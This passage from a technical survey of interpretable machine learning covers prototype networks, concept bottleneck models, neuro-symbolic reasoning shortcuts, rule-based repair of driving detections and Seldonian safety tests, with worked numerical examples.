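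### Patches that look alike only to the network

A person who reads "this patch looks like that one" thinks of shape, colour and texture, but the network measures a distance between two lists of numbers. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed with two experiments on bird photographs that this distance can fail to match how similar the patches look to a person.

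In the first, they took a photograph in which the network had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They added noise, too faint for people to see, that was designed to move the match elsewhere. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with very high similarity, and still named the right species. The experiment shows that such a mismatch can happen, but photographs rarely contain this kind of noise by accident.

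The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image, to the training photographs of half the species. When they gave the trained network an uncompressed photograph of one of these species, the similarities fell sharply, even though the picture looked almost the same to a person. The network had partly learned to recognise the compression, but nothing in its explanations revealed this, so a doctor would still see a sensible patch next to a sensible prototype.

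Something similar could happen in a hospital if most patients with cancer were scanned on one machine. The radiologist's marks would not prevent it, because they control which part of the image the model uses but not which property of that part. A prototype could be centered exactly on the spicules and still respond to the machine's noise.

In these experiments, training on altered images made the networks more robust to such changes but less accurate. Comparisons between prototype networks and ordinary ones do not measure this loss of accuracy, which came from trying to make the explanation more dependable.

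### Highlighted regions that leave something out

The heat map can also mislead readers about location. Each cell of the grid corresponds to a small square of the image, but the layers below it have already mixed in information from a wider area. Parts of the image outside the highlighted area therefore also affected the similarity.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) measures this effect by drawing a box around the highlighted region and changing only pixels outside it. If the explanation were accurate, the similarity would stay the same. In one example it fell by 75%, and in another the highlighted region moved. The benchmark searches for the most damaging changes, so ordinary background variation would probably have less effect.

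Barnett and colleagues list as an advantage that their model's explanation is "guaranteed to match model reasoning". The guarantee holds for the last steps, because the similarities and weights produce the score, but it does not extend to the highlighted region. The 94% figure describes where the heat map is strongest, and tissue outside the mass may still have influenced those cells.

Sacha and colleagues also propose a remedy. During training, the network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and a penalty applies if the two heat maps differ. They report that this reduces the problem in several kinds of prototype network. It could be combined with the penalty based on the radiologist's marks, which controls where the heat map is strongest, while this one makes the model depend on that area.

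### What people make of the explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people, including two based on prototypes. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When shown four predictions with explanations, they picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People and prototype networks also disagreed about which patches were similar.

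The participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would have given them up only for a model that was 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate, depending on the setting. But explanations of wrong answers often convinced these same people, so their preference is weak evidence that the explanations help.

Most of the participants were not bird experts, and Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. A radiologist looking at a spiculated margin can draw on far more knowledge. Barnett and colleagues left a study with radiologists to future work.

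*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises two other objections: the test asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which tend to be unreliable, and it hid the similarity scores that the network uses to decide. The second objection is fair, but Kim and colleagues removed these details because of what they learned in pilot studies. A full explanation of one bird prediction contains ten prototypes, their source images, heat maps, scores and weights. If people need a shortened version, they can no longer check the whole calculation, and the advantage over a post hoc explanation shrinks.

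### Later prototype networks

Several later designs address what a match means, since a patch of blue wing could stand for the colour, the feathers or the shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much properties such as hue, texture and shape matter to each prototype. This clarifies what a match means, but it adds a post hoc method to a network designed to avoid one.

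*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead shows several training patches for each prototype, so that a person can see what the patches have in common. If they are all the same blue but have different shapes, the prototype is probably about colour. The new version's accuracy on standard image collections was comparable to the earlier version's.

*FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor for mammograms with prototypes of different sizes. Some cover a large part of the mass and others a small detail, and the user can choose the scale. This suits margins better than a single patch size because a radiologist considers both the overall outline and individual spicules.

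The basic design is still in use. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes it with the same three parts that Chen and colleagues introduced: a network that extracts features, a layer that compares them with prototypes, and a final layer that adds up the evidence. The prototype layer needs only a grid of features, so engineers can attach it to newer networks, and some have done so with vision transformers. In a transformer, however, every patch can exchange information with every other patch before the comparison. The highlighted region may then be an even poorer guide to which pixels mattered, which makes the test by Sacha and colleagues more important.

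## In the network: a layer of named concepts feeding logical rules

A prototype network shows which patch of an image matched, but a person still has to guess whether the colour, the texture or the shape produced the match. Another design removes this guess by having the network predict properties that people have already named, called concepts, such as "bone spur" or "red light", and basing the decision on those predictions. If written rules turn the concepts into a decision, a person can follow that step completely. How useful the explanation is depends on whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

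### Correcting a concept by hand

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe the simplest version in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They took an ordinary image network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match human-supplied labels. The rest of the model receives only these concept values. The Moorfields system works in much the same way, but with a tissue map instead of a list of concepts.

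One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. The model predicted ten concepts that radiologists use for grading, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and a small network turned the ten values into a grade. Predicting concepts first did not reduce accuracy. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.42, compared with 0.44 for a network without concepts. Another task was to identify 200 bird species using 112 concepts such as wing colour. Here the concepts reduced accuracy, as the best concept model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

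A person can change a concept's value and see how the answer changes. If the model reports a bone spur that a radiologist recognises as a flaw in the image, the radiologist can correct that value and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's values with ones that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulation doesn't show how well doctors would choose which concepts to correct.

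Correction can also backfire. In one way of training the model, a single loss covers both the grade and the concepts:

$$L_{\text{grade}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, correcting the predicted concepts helped. With $\lambda = 0.01$, training gave far more weight to the grade than to the concepts, and replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The predicted values had drifted during training towards whatever helped predict the grade, so the true values no longer suited the rest of the model.

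The X-ray model used a neural network to turn concepts into a grade. A radiologist could see and experiment with the ten concept values, but could not read how the model combined them.

### Computing a sum from uncertain digits

DeepProbLog, the framework behind the digit adder, uses a written program for that last step. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) built it by extending an existing logic language so that a program can call a neural network and treat its outputs as the probabilities of facts.

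Because the network's classifications are rarely certain, the program has to include every pair of digits that adds up to a given sum. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account of the language, gives an example with images of a 0 and a 1.

| | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image of a 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Image of a 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The remaining probability belongs to larger digits, which cannot be part of a sum of 1. Only two pairs can produce that sum, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, so

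$$P(\text{sum} = 1) = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50$$

Training uses the same formula. Manhaeve and colleagues gave the system pairs of images labelled only with their sum. If the correct sum is 1, training adjusts the network to raise the 0.50. Adding one percentage point to the probability that the left image is a 0 raises the total by 0.6 points, while adding one to the probability that it is a 1 raises the total by only 0.2. Training therefore pushes the network mainly towards reading the left image as a 0. The trained digit reader also works on multi-digit numbers without further training, because only the program has to change.

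### What a person can trace

The best argument for this design is that every decision can be traced to the symbols that produced it, and the explanation is the calculation itself. A person who asks why the system gave the sum 1 a probability of 50% can get a complete answer: 48 percentage points come from reading the images as 0 and 1, and two from reading them as 1 and 0. Marra and colleagues, who wrote up discussions from a workshop held by the French research organisation CNRS in October 2026, add that people can correct a wrong symbol in the trace and perhaps use the correction to retrain the model.

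Their two conditions are that the reasoning is short enough to follow and that the network and the rules give the symbols the same meaning. As with the misread 3, the trace doesn't show why the network read an image as it did. Researchers can investigate that with other methods, including formal explanations that span both components.

### Rules used only as a training penalty

A system that uses its rules only during training, like the lake model, leaves no trace to read. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a common method of this kind, the semantic loss, in which a neural network predicts both the concepts and the decision. The training objective includes the penalty

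$$-\log \sum_{c \,\text{ consistent with the rule and the label}} p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability that the network gives to a combination of concepts $c$. Suppose the rule is that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may otherwise go. A training image has the label "stop", and the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the penalty is only 0.08. If the network had given both a probability of 0.1, the sum would be 0.19 and the penalty 1.66.

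After training, the network outputs its decision directly, without applying the rule. This takes less memory and computation than logical reasoning, but the network can identify a pedestrian and still output a decision to drive on. DeepProbLog prevents this by assigning zero probability to any decision that contradicts the concepts.

Correcting a concept doesn't change the answer in such a system either. Koh and colleagues make this point about networks that predict concepts as a side output. Their own network of this kind misidentified 16.2% of the birds, fewer than any of their bottleneck models, so a designer may be tempted to choose it.

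### Right decisions from wrong concepts

An explicit rule does not guarantee that the network learns the right concepts. Suppose engineers keep the driving rule in the system and train the network on dashcam images labelled only "stop" or "go". The network might learn to report a red light when it detects a pedestrian and a pedestrian when it detects a red light. Both require the car to stop, so every decision is still right and training produces no error signal to correct the mistake. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives accurate answers that comply with the rules but connects its concepts to the wrong things.

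The mistake matters once somebody reuses the concepts. For example, an ambulance in an emergency may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. Even if engineers write this new rule correctly, the vehicle can be dangerous if they attach the rule to the same network.

| On the road | Network's report | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops correctly | Stops needlessly |
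| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops correctly | Drives on |
| Both | Both | Stops correctly | Stops correctly |
| Neither | Neither | Goes correctly | Goes correctly |

The explanations are wrong even in the ordinary car. When it stops for a pedestrian, the trace gives a red light as the reason. The trace is faithful, because the program did derive "stop" from "red light", but there was no red light on the road. Formal checks have the same weakness. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is true, but in this network the proof would show that it stops when the network detects a red light.

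Marra and colleagues give a more extreme example. The system receives three images of digits and is told only that the first two digits must add up to the third, not what the sum is. A network that reads every image as 0 always satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

### Why more data may not help

Shortcuts are a problem of identifiability, which means that the training data cannot single out the intended model even if there is an unlimited amount of it. Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct concepts for an image $x$, $f(x)$ the concepts that the network reports, and $\beta$ the rules that turn concepts into a decision. Training on decisions checks only that

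$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta(f^*(x))$$

If the rules give the same decision for two different sets of concepts, this equation can hold even though $f$ is wrong.

In the driving example, the correct decision is "stop" for a red light, for a pedestrian and for both. A network flexible enough to learn any mapping could classify each of these three situations as any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings. All 27 produce the correct decision, but only one identifies every situation correctly. More dashcam images with the same labels would not rule out any of them.

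Digit addition, where the sum is known, has no shortcuts if the same network reads each image separately and the training data cover enough pairs. Two images of a 4 with the label 8 force the network to read a 4 as 4, and the same argument works for every other digit. With fewer examples, shortcuts can appear. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could satisfy both by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. A network that processes both images at once could also swap the left and right digits, since their order doesn't affect the sum.

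*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as those of arithmetic that wraps around. For example, if training checks only the last digit of each sum, a network could read every digit as five higher, wrapping from 9 to 0, and always pass. It would read 7 + 4 as 2 + 9, and both sums end in 1.

Engineers can look for such symmetries before training. A tool called countrss estimates how many shortcuts a set of rules and training examples allows. This is useful because a system that has learned a shortcut can still score perfectly on the usual test, accuracy on new cases.

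### How often the concepts are wrong

The theory shows that shortcuts are possible, but not how common they are. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) provide some measurements in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. They compared two kinds of hybrid that both pass symbols to a written program. In one, a network learned the symbols from final answers alone, using a system called Scallop. In the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a large pretrained model, named the symbols when prompted. They then checked whether the trained network's symbols were correct in the cases that the trained hybrid got right and the prompted one got wrong.

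| Task | Right answers with correct symbols |
|---|---|
| Working out family relations from a story | 0% |
| Naming a plant from a photograph of a leaf | 16% |
| Answering questions about a scene of simple objects | 14% |

In one story, the trained network produced an unsupported fact, that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program used it to reach the correct answer. In one scene, the network classified a large sphere as small, but this did not affect the answer because the program did not use the sphere.

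Stein and colleagues looked only at cases where the other hybrid had failed. Such cases are often hard to read, and in some the program itself was flawed, so correct symbols would have led to a wrong answer. Across all correct answers, the share that rests on wrong symbols is therefore probably much lower than the figures of more than 80% reported here. The leaf figure is also uncertain because it depends on human judges. They disagreed with the trained network about the leaf's edge in 59% of cases and about its shape in 60%, but they hardly agreed with one another on texture. Even so, in the cases studied, the trained hybrid's advantage came mostly from wrong symbols that happened to work, and the answers alone would not have revealed this.

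### Labelling the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, as Koh and colleagues did. If people mark the pedestrians in the dashcam images, a network that labels pedestrians as red lights no longer fits the training data. But this requires the labour that hybrids trained only on final answers were supposed to save. A flexible network could be right on the labelled combinations of concepts and wrong on the others, so in the worst case people have to label every combination, which means more than a million for twenty yes-or-no concepts.

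*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a version based on prototypes that needs less labeling. People label a few examples of each concept, and the network assigns a new image to the concept whose examples are closest in its internal description. This works only if the concepts form separate clusters in that description. As the compressed bird photographs showed, this closeness can also depend on features that people don't notice.

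In the overview by Marconato and colleagues, both methods prevented all shortcuts in digit addition and in two collections of artificial images. Researchers had tried four of the ten listed remedies, including these two, on real dashcam images, and none removed every shortcut.

### Adding rules or tasks

Engineers can also make the rules less ambiguous. For example, they can add a rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, a network that mistakes the pedestrian for a red light would then report both colors and break the rule. This takes little work, but it requires someone who understands the ambiguity and images that contain the right combination. It is also impossible for some tasks, such as addition, where the rules are fixed.

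Another option is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. For the two sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, one could also ask whether the left digit is larger than the right. This rules out the shortcut above but permits another, in which the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product instead of the comparison. A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, so their claim that only the correct reading then remains isn't quite right for these two examples. Using all three tasks together would exclude the swap too.

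The slip shows that choosing extra tasks by hand is hard, even with four digits. Each task also needs its own labels, and researchers have no efficient general method for finding a set of tasks that removes all shortcuts.

### Making the network admit doubt

Most networks in these hybrids are very confident about the concepts affected by any remaining shortcuts, when it would be better for them to be uncertain. This is partly because many of them give each concept its own independent probability.

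If a network is trained on pairs of images of the digits 0 and 1, with labels that record only whether the two digits are the same, it can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every answer right. For an image of a 1 followed by a 0, a network that reflected this ambiguity would give 50% to "1, 0" and 50% to "0, 1". But if it sets each digit to 50% independently, it gives 25% to each of the four combinations, including "1, 1" and "0, 0", which imply the wrong answer. Training penalises this, which pushes the network towards high confidence in one reading. Marra and colleagues point out that independence is a choice made for particular models and that hybrids in general don't need it.

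A method called bears gets around the problem by training several concept networks and rewarding them for interpreting the inputs differently while still giving correct answers. One network may confuse pedestrians with red lights while another does not. Averaging their predictions produces high uncertainty about these two concepts and low uncertainty about green lights, on which the networks agree. Five to ten networks are usually enough, but that still multiplies the computation needed for training. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single, more complex network and matches or improves on these results.

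Neither method corrects a concept. An ambulance that cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a red light still has to stop or go. The uncertainty is most useful beforehand, because engineers can use it to choose which concepts to label. In experiments, this removed shortcuts with fewer labels than standard methods needed.

### Taking the symbols from a pretrained model

A large pretrained model has already learned what people usually mean by "pedestrian" and "red light", so it does not have to infer the meanings from a rule about stopping. Some designers use such models instead of human labels to build a concept bottleneck. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes methods that get a list of relevant concepts from a language model or a knowledge base, then use CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to measure how well each concept's name matches an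 image. Other designers have the pretrained model name the symbols for every new case and pass them to a program, as in the prompted hybrid that Stein and colleagues tested.

That hybrid needed no training, and its accuracy was mixed. The best prompted version beat the best trained one by 39 percentage points on family relations and 15 on simple scenes, but lost by 11 on sums of five handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on leaves. The gaps generally narrowed as the pretrained models grew. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

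Some of the lost accuracy may be a good sign. The program for leaves relies on whether the edge is smooth or finely toothed, which often isn't visible in the photograph. The prompted model's outputs matched what the leaf looked like but led to the wrong species, while the trained network's outputs led to the right species whether or not they matched the leaf. For someone who wants an explanation, the prompted model's wrong answer is easier to understand and correct.

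The symbols can inherit the pretrained model's mistakes. Marconato and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts, and Marra and colleagues warned in 2026 that concept models built without human labels can pick up mismatched meanings. A designer still needs some labelled examples to check whether the model uses each concept as the rules require, although checking takes far fewer labels than training.

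### Concepts that carry more than their names

Even with labels, a concept can carry information that its name does not cover, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a bird model typically gives "curved beak" a score of 0.81 for one species and 0.84 for another. A person would read both scores as "curved", but the next layer can learn to use the difference to tell the species apart. The beak then appears in the explanation even though part of the evidence was something else.

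In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the accuracy on the standard bird photographs the concepts could account for. They trained classifiers on the attributes people had recorded for each photograph, without the images. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds. Widely used concept models score above 70%, and the best one by Koh and colleagues scored 80%. The recorded attributes contain errors because only one online worker described each photograph, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

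The training labels explain part of it. Koh and colleagues reduced labelling errors by majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels, even if the bird's legs are hidden. These labels agree with the descriptions of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time, but their models matched the labels about 97% of the time. According to Saralajew and colleagues, a model can get so far above 82% only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the image. In effect, the network recognises the species first and then fills in the attributes, which is the reverse of what the explanation implies.

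To find out where the extra information came from, the researchers restricted a network so that each concept score depended on a small patch of the image. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the species from these scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the leaked information had come from outside the relevant patch. Small patches did not fully solve the problem, because the network still used the head to predict attributes of the wings, body and tail.

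Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If the score for "curved beak" has come to encode evidence for a species, a person who corrects it after looking at the beak also changes that evidence without meaning to. The X-ray model that got worse after correction probably had a similar problem.

Some leakage may be acceptable. If the list of concepts omits something the task requires, a model that uses only those concepts cannot be accurate, and Saralajew and colleagues do not treat every gain from leakage as a defect. A written rule allows less leakage than a trained layer because it cannot learn to extract extra information from the difference between concept scores of 0.81 and 0.84. If a system learns both its concepts and its rules, however, errors in one can cancel out errors in the other, and accurate concept labels don't guarantee that it learns the right rules.

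Designers can test for leakage by covering the relevant part of the image. If the beak is hidden and the score for "curved beak" stays the same, the score depends on something else. Saralajew and colleagues ran this test on concept embedding models, a popular variant that passes extra numbers along with each concept, and the scores barely changed.

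## On the outputs: correcting a driving system's detections with rules

A written rule can also act on a network's outputs after the network has produced them. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) tried this on 22 dashcam videos of about eight minutes each. People had drawn boxes around the road users and traffic lights in the videos and labelled each box. Of the 41 possible labels, 10 describe the kind of agent (such as a pedestrian, a car or a traffic light), 19 describe what it is doing and 12 describe where it is.

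The team wrote 243 requirements for these labels, 214 of which forbid two labels from occurring together, as in "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time". Another 27 limit which agents can do what. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The last two require an agent in every box and a location for everything except traffic lights. The 41 yes-or-no labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which 4,985,868 satisfy the requirements.

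Writing the rules took far less work than labelling the videos. The team kept only rules that every human label in the dataset satisfied, and left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians often cross elsewhere.

### How often detectors broke the rules

Giunchiglia and colleagues first trained six standard detectors on the videos without the rules. A detector gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and predicts the label if the score is above a threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and most broke about two. All six detectors sometimes reported a light as both red and green. The most accurate detector broke more rules than the least accurate one.

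The 90% figure probably overstates how often the detectors produced contradictory labels. If the threshold is so high that no label passes, a prediction breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require an agent and a location. Many of the failures at high thresholds are therefore probably due to missing labels rather than contradictions.

### Rules in training, after prediction, or both

To use the rules in training, the team added a penalty to the loss:

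$$\alpha \sum_i \big(1 - t(r_i)\big)$$

Here $t(r_i)$ is the degree to which the scores satisfy rule $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. In one of the three versions tested, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, $t$ is the sum of the scores for the conditions that would each satisfy the rule, capped at 1. Take the rule that red and green can't both be present. If red has a score of 0.9 and green 0.6, then "not red" gets 0.1 and "not green" gets 0.4, so the rule holds to degree 0.5 and the penalty is $0.5\alpha$.

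A repair step applies the rules after prediction by replacing a forbidden set of labels with an allowed one. One version makes as few changes as possible. Another also accounts for how reliable each label is.

The table gives the average accuracy of the six detectors. The measure, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector puts the right labels on boxes that largely overlap the ones a person drew.

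| Use of the rules | Average accuracy | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.57 | Over 90% |
| Training penalty (Łukasiewicz) | 30.25 | No significant reduction |
| Repair with fewest changes | 29.30 | None |
| Repair weighted by reliability | 29.64 | None |
| Training penalty and weighted repair | 30.35 | None |

The penalty improved accuracy a little but hardly affected how often the detectors broke the rules. One reason may be that its formula adds up the labels' scores. If all ten agent labels have a score of 0.1, the total is 1, so the rule that every box needs an agent counts as fully satisfied, even though no agent label comes near a threshold of 0.5.

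The gain of 0.07 from weighted repair alone is too small to mean much, since the team reported the best result from nine thresholds. The more useful finding is that weighted repair made the detections satisfy every rule without lowering accuracy. Repair that ignored reliability and made the fewest possible changes lowered every detector's score.

### Finding the cheapest repair

The repair step solves an optimisation problem. Let $p$ be the predicted labels, $q$ a possible replacement and $w_i$ the cost of changing label $i$. The step looks for

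$$\min_q \sum_{i:\, q_i \neq p_i} w_i \quad \text{such that } q \text{ satisfies every rule}$$

In the best-performing version, the penalty for changing a label is the detector's average precision on that label multiplied by its confidence in this case. The confidence is the detector's score if it predicted the label, and one minus that score if it did not.

Take an invented detector with three labels and a threshold of 0.5.

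| Label | Score | Predicted | Average precision | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Green | 0.6 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| Traffic light | 0.4 | No | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

Suppose there are three rules, simplified from ROAD-R: nothing shows both red and green, anything that shows red is a traffic light, and anything that shows green is a traffic light. The prediction breaks all three because it includes red and green but not traffic light. Of the eight possible combinations of these three labels, four satisfy the rules.

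| Allowed set | Changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Red, traffic light | Remove green, add traffic light | 0.60 |
| No labels | Remove red and green | 0.69 |
| Green, traffic light | Remove red, add traffic light | 0.81 |
| Traffic light | Remove red and green, add traffic light | 1.05 |

The system therefore reports a red traffic light. If every change had been weighted equally, the first three sets would have tied at two changes each, and the system might have reported a green light instead.

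With 41 labels, there are too many possible sets to list, and in the worst case the search time grows extremely fast with the number of labels. Giunchiglia and colleagues used a MaxSAT solver, a program that must satisfy some statements (here the rules) and violates the others (here the detector's predictions) as little as possible. The solver took about a millisecond at most. A changed label gets a score just past the threshold, so it normally ranks as less certain than the labels the detector chose itself.

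### What the repair explains

An engineer can turn this calculation into a complete account of the correction. In the example, the account would list the three broken rules, the removal of "green", the addition of "traffic light" and the total penalty of 0.60. It could add that the next-best option had a penalty of 0.69, showing that the choice was close. The account is faithful because the calculation it describes also produced the output.

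This account does not explain why the detector gave green a score of 0.6. It would be the same whether sunlight on the lens or a shop sign behind the light caused the error. It also covers only predictions that broke a rule, because the repair step changes nothing when the detector's labels are already allowed.

Rules can correct driving commands in the same way. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that receives a proposed acceleration and steering angle, uses rules to turn the current scene into limits on each, and outputs the closest command within those limits. If a network proposes to speed up and a rule about a pedestrian requires firm braking, the log can record which limit applied and how much it changed the command. But the limits depend on the description of the scene, so the guard cannot brake for a pedestrian who is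 missing from it. Marra and colleagues note that guarantees from such guards rest on assumptions about perception.

### Allowed and still wrong

The rules exclude impossible combinations of labels, but most errors are possible combinations. If the light in the example was really green, the repaired output, a red traffic light, satisfies every rule but is false. A detector that labelled every box "car, moving away, in our lane" would also satisfy all 243 requirements, even for a box containing a child.

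The rules also apply to one box at a time. If the detector draws no box around a pedestrian, there are no labels to check. Two boxes around the same traffic light, one labelled red and the other green, do not break any rule.

Some of the rules are false as statements about roads. One forbids a traffic light from being red and amber together, although British lights show both just before turning green. Another says "A cyclist cannot brake", although a different rule in the same list includes cyclists among the agents that can. The label for braking mentions lit brake lights, which may be why annotators never gave it to a cyclist, and the team kept rules that matched the annotations. If a detector correctly labels a cyclist as braking, the repair step has to delete one of the two labels, and the explanation for the deletion would be a false rule. Because the rules are readable, a person who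 sees a false one can remove it.

A network that obeys the rules on one image may still break them on a nearly identical one. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) uses part of ROAD-R to check whether small changes to the input could make two networks break rules they had satisfied. A repair step would make the outputs obey the rules again, but the labels might still change from one allowed set to another.

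### Letting a language model write the rules

Experts wrote the ROAD-R rules by hand. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could translate plain English descriptions into formal rules for 18 tasks, including ROAD-R. They then trained a network with each set of rules.

Their system used a semantic probabilistic layer, which applies the rules both in training and in use. The layer gives every forbidden set of labels a probability of zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, rather than repairing a single prediction. If the three scores in the traffic-light example are independent probabilities, the detector gives "red, traffic light" a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4%. The four allowed sets together have only 20.8%, so rescaling raises "red, traffic light" to 14.4 / 20.8, or about 69%. The 20.8% also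 means that the detector put almost four fifths of its probability on combinations that cannot occur.

The largest of the three language models in this test, gpt-oss-120b, wrote usable rules for all 18 tasks, and for 16 of them its rules allowed exactly the same answers as the experts' rules. ROAD-R was one of the two exceptions, and the network's F1 score there was 0.31 with the experts' rules and 0.09 lower with gpt-oss-120b's. The two smaller models wrote no usable rules for ROAD-R.

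Bad rules may not explain the whole drop. On another task the score also fell by 0.09 with rules that were exactly equivalent to the experts', so training alone can produce differences of this size. The language models were fairly small open ones, and stronger models would probably write better rules.

Rules that are too strict are more dangerous than rules that are too loose. In one task, a small model's rules allowed only 2% of the valid answers, and the F1 score dropped by 0.11. In another, the rules allowed 75% more answers than they should have, with little effect, because the network can learn during training that some allowed answers are unlikely. But if a rule forbids the correct answer, the layer gives that answer a probability of zero whatever the image shows. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that experts inspect and correct the generated rules, which is practical only if the list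 is short enough to read.

### Testing a whole model before use

For rules at the outputs, Beaudouin and colleagues did not cite a repair step. They wrote that expert rules can act as "a form of output filter" and cited Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. That work describes learning algorithms that let a user define undesirable behaviour and limit the probability of getting a model that shows it. Thomas and colleagues call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The guarantee has the form

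$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $D$ is the training data, $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm produces from it, and $g$ measures the undesirable behaviour, with anything above zero being unacceptable. The user chooses $\delta$, for example 5%.

The algorithm divides the data into two parts. It uses the first to choose a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test, then uses the second to run that test on the candidate. If the test gives enough confidence that the model is acceptable, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

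Suppose a hospital wants a model that gives harmful advice in at most 10% of cases, with $\delta$ = 5%. The candidate gives harmful advice in 12 of 200 held-out cases, or 6%. Hoeffding's inequality, a conservative bound that holds for any data distribution, adds a margin of 8.7 percentage points. The true rate could therefore be as high as 14.7%, so the algorithm returns no solution. With 2,000 cases and the same observed rate, the margin falls to 2.7 points and the upper limit to 8.7%, so the model passes.

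Student's t-test, which relies on an approximation, would have given an upper limit of about 8.8% with only 200 cases. Thomas and colleagues use both kinds of test and call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if its guarantee depends on assumptions that are reasonable but not strictly true.

In one experiment, they predicted the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page about the work, puts the gap at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The new algorithms kept the gap within the user-defined limit of 0.05. In another experiment, on simulated patients with diabetes, a standard algorithm often chose insulin doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so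 in 200 trials.

"Acceptance test" would be a more accurate name for the safety test than "filter". A filter at the outputs of a driving system checks every prediction, whereas the safety test runs once, on a whole model, and then lets all of that model's decisions through unchanged. The $\delta$ of 5% is the chance that the algorithm returns an unacceptable model, not the share of patients who get bad advice. One could say that the test filters the learning algorithm's output, which is a model, but "filter" still leaves out the first stage, where the limit already influences which candidate the algorithm chooses.

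A university that uses such an algorithm can give applicants the global explanation that, with about 95% confidence, the average errors for men and women differ by no more than 0.05 points. The test doesn't explain an individual applicant's predicted grade. "No Solution Found" also explains little. According to UMass, the user may have asked for something impossible, such as several conflicting definitions of fairness, or may have supplied too little data. In the hospital example, the rejected and accepted models had the same observed rate of harm.

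### A reliability score beside each decision

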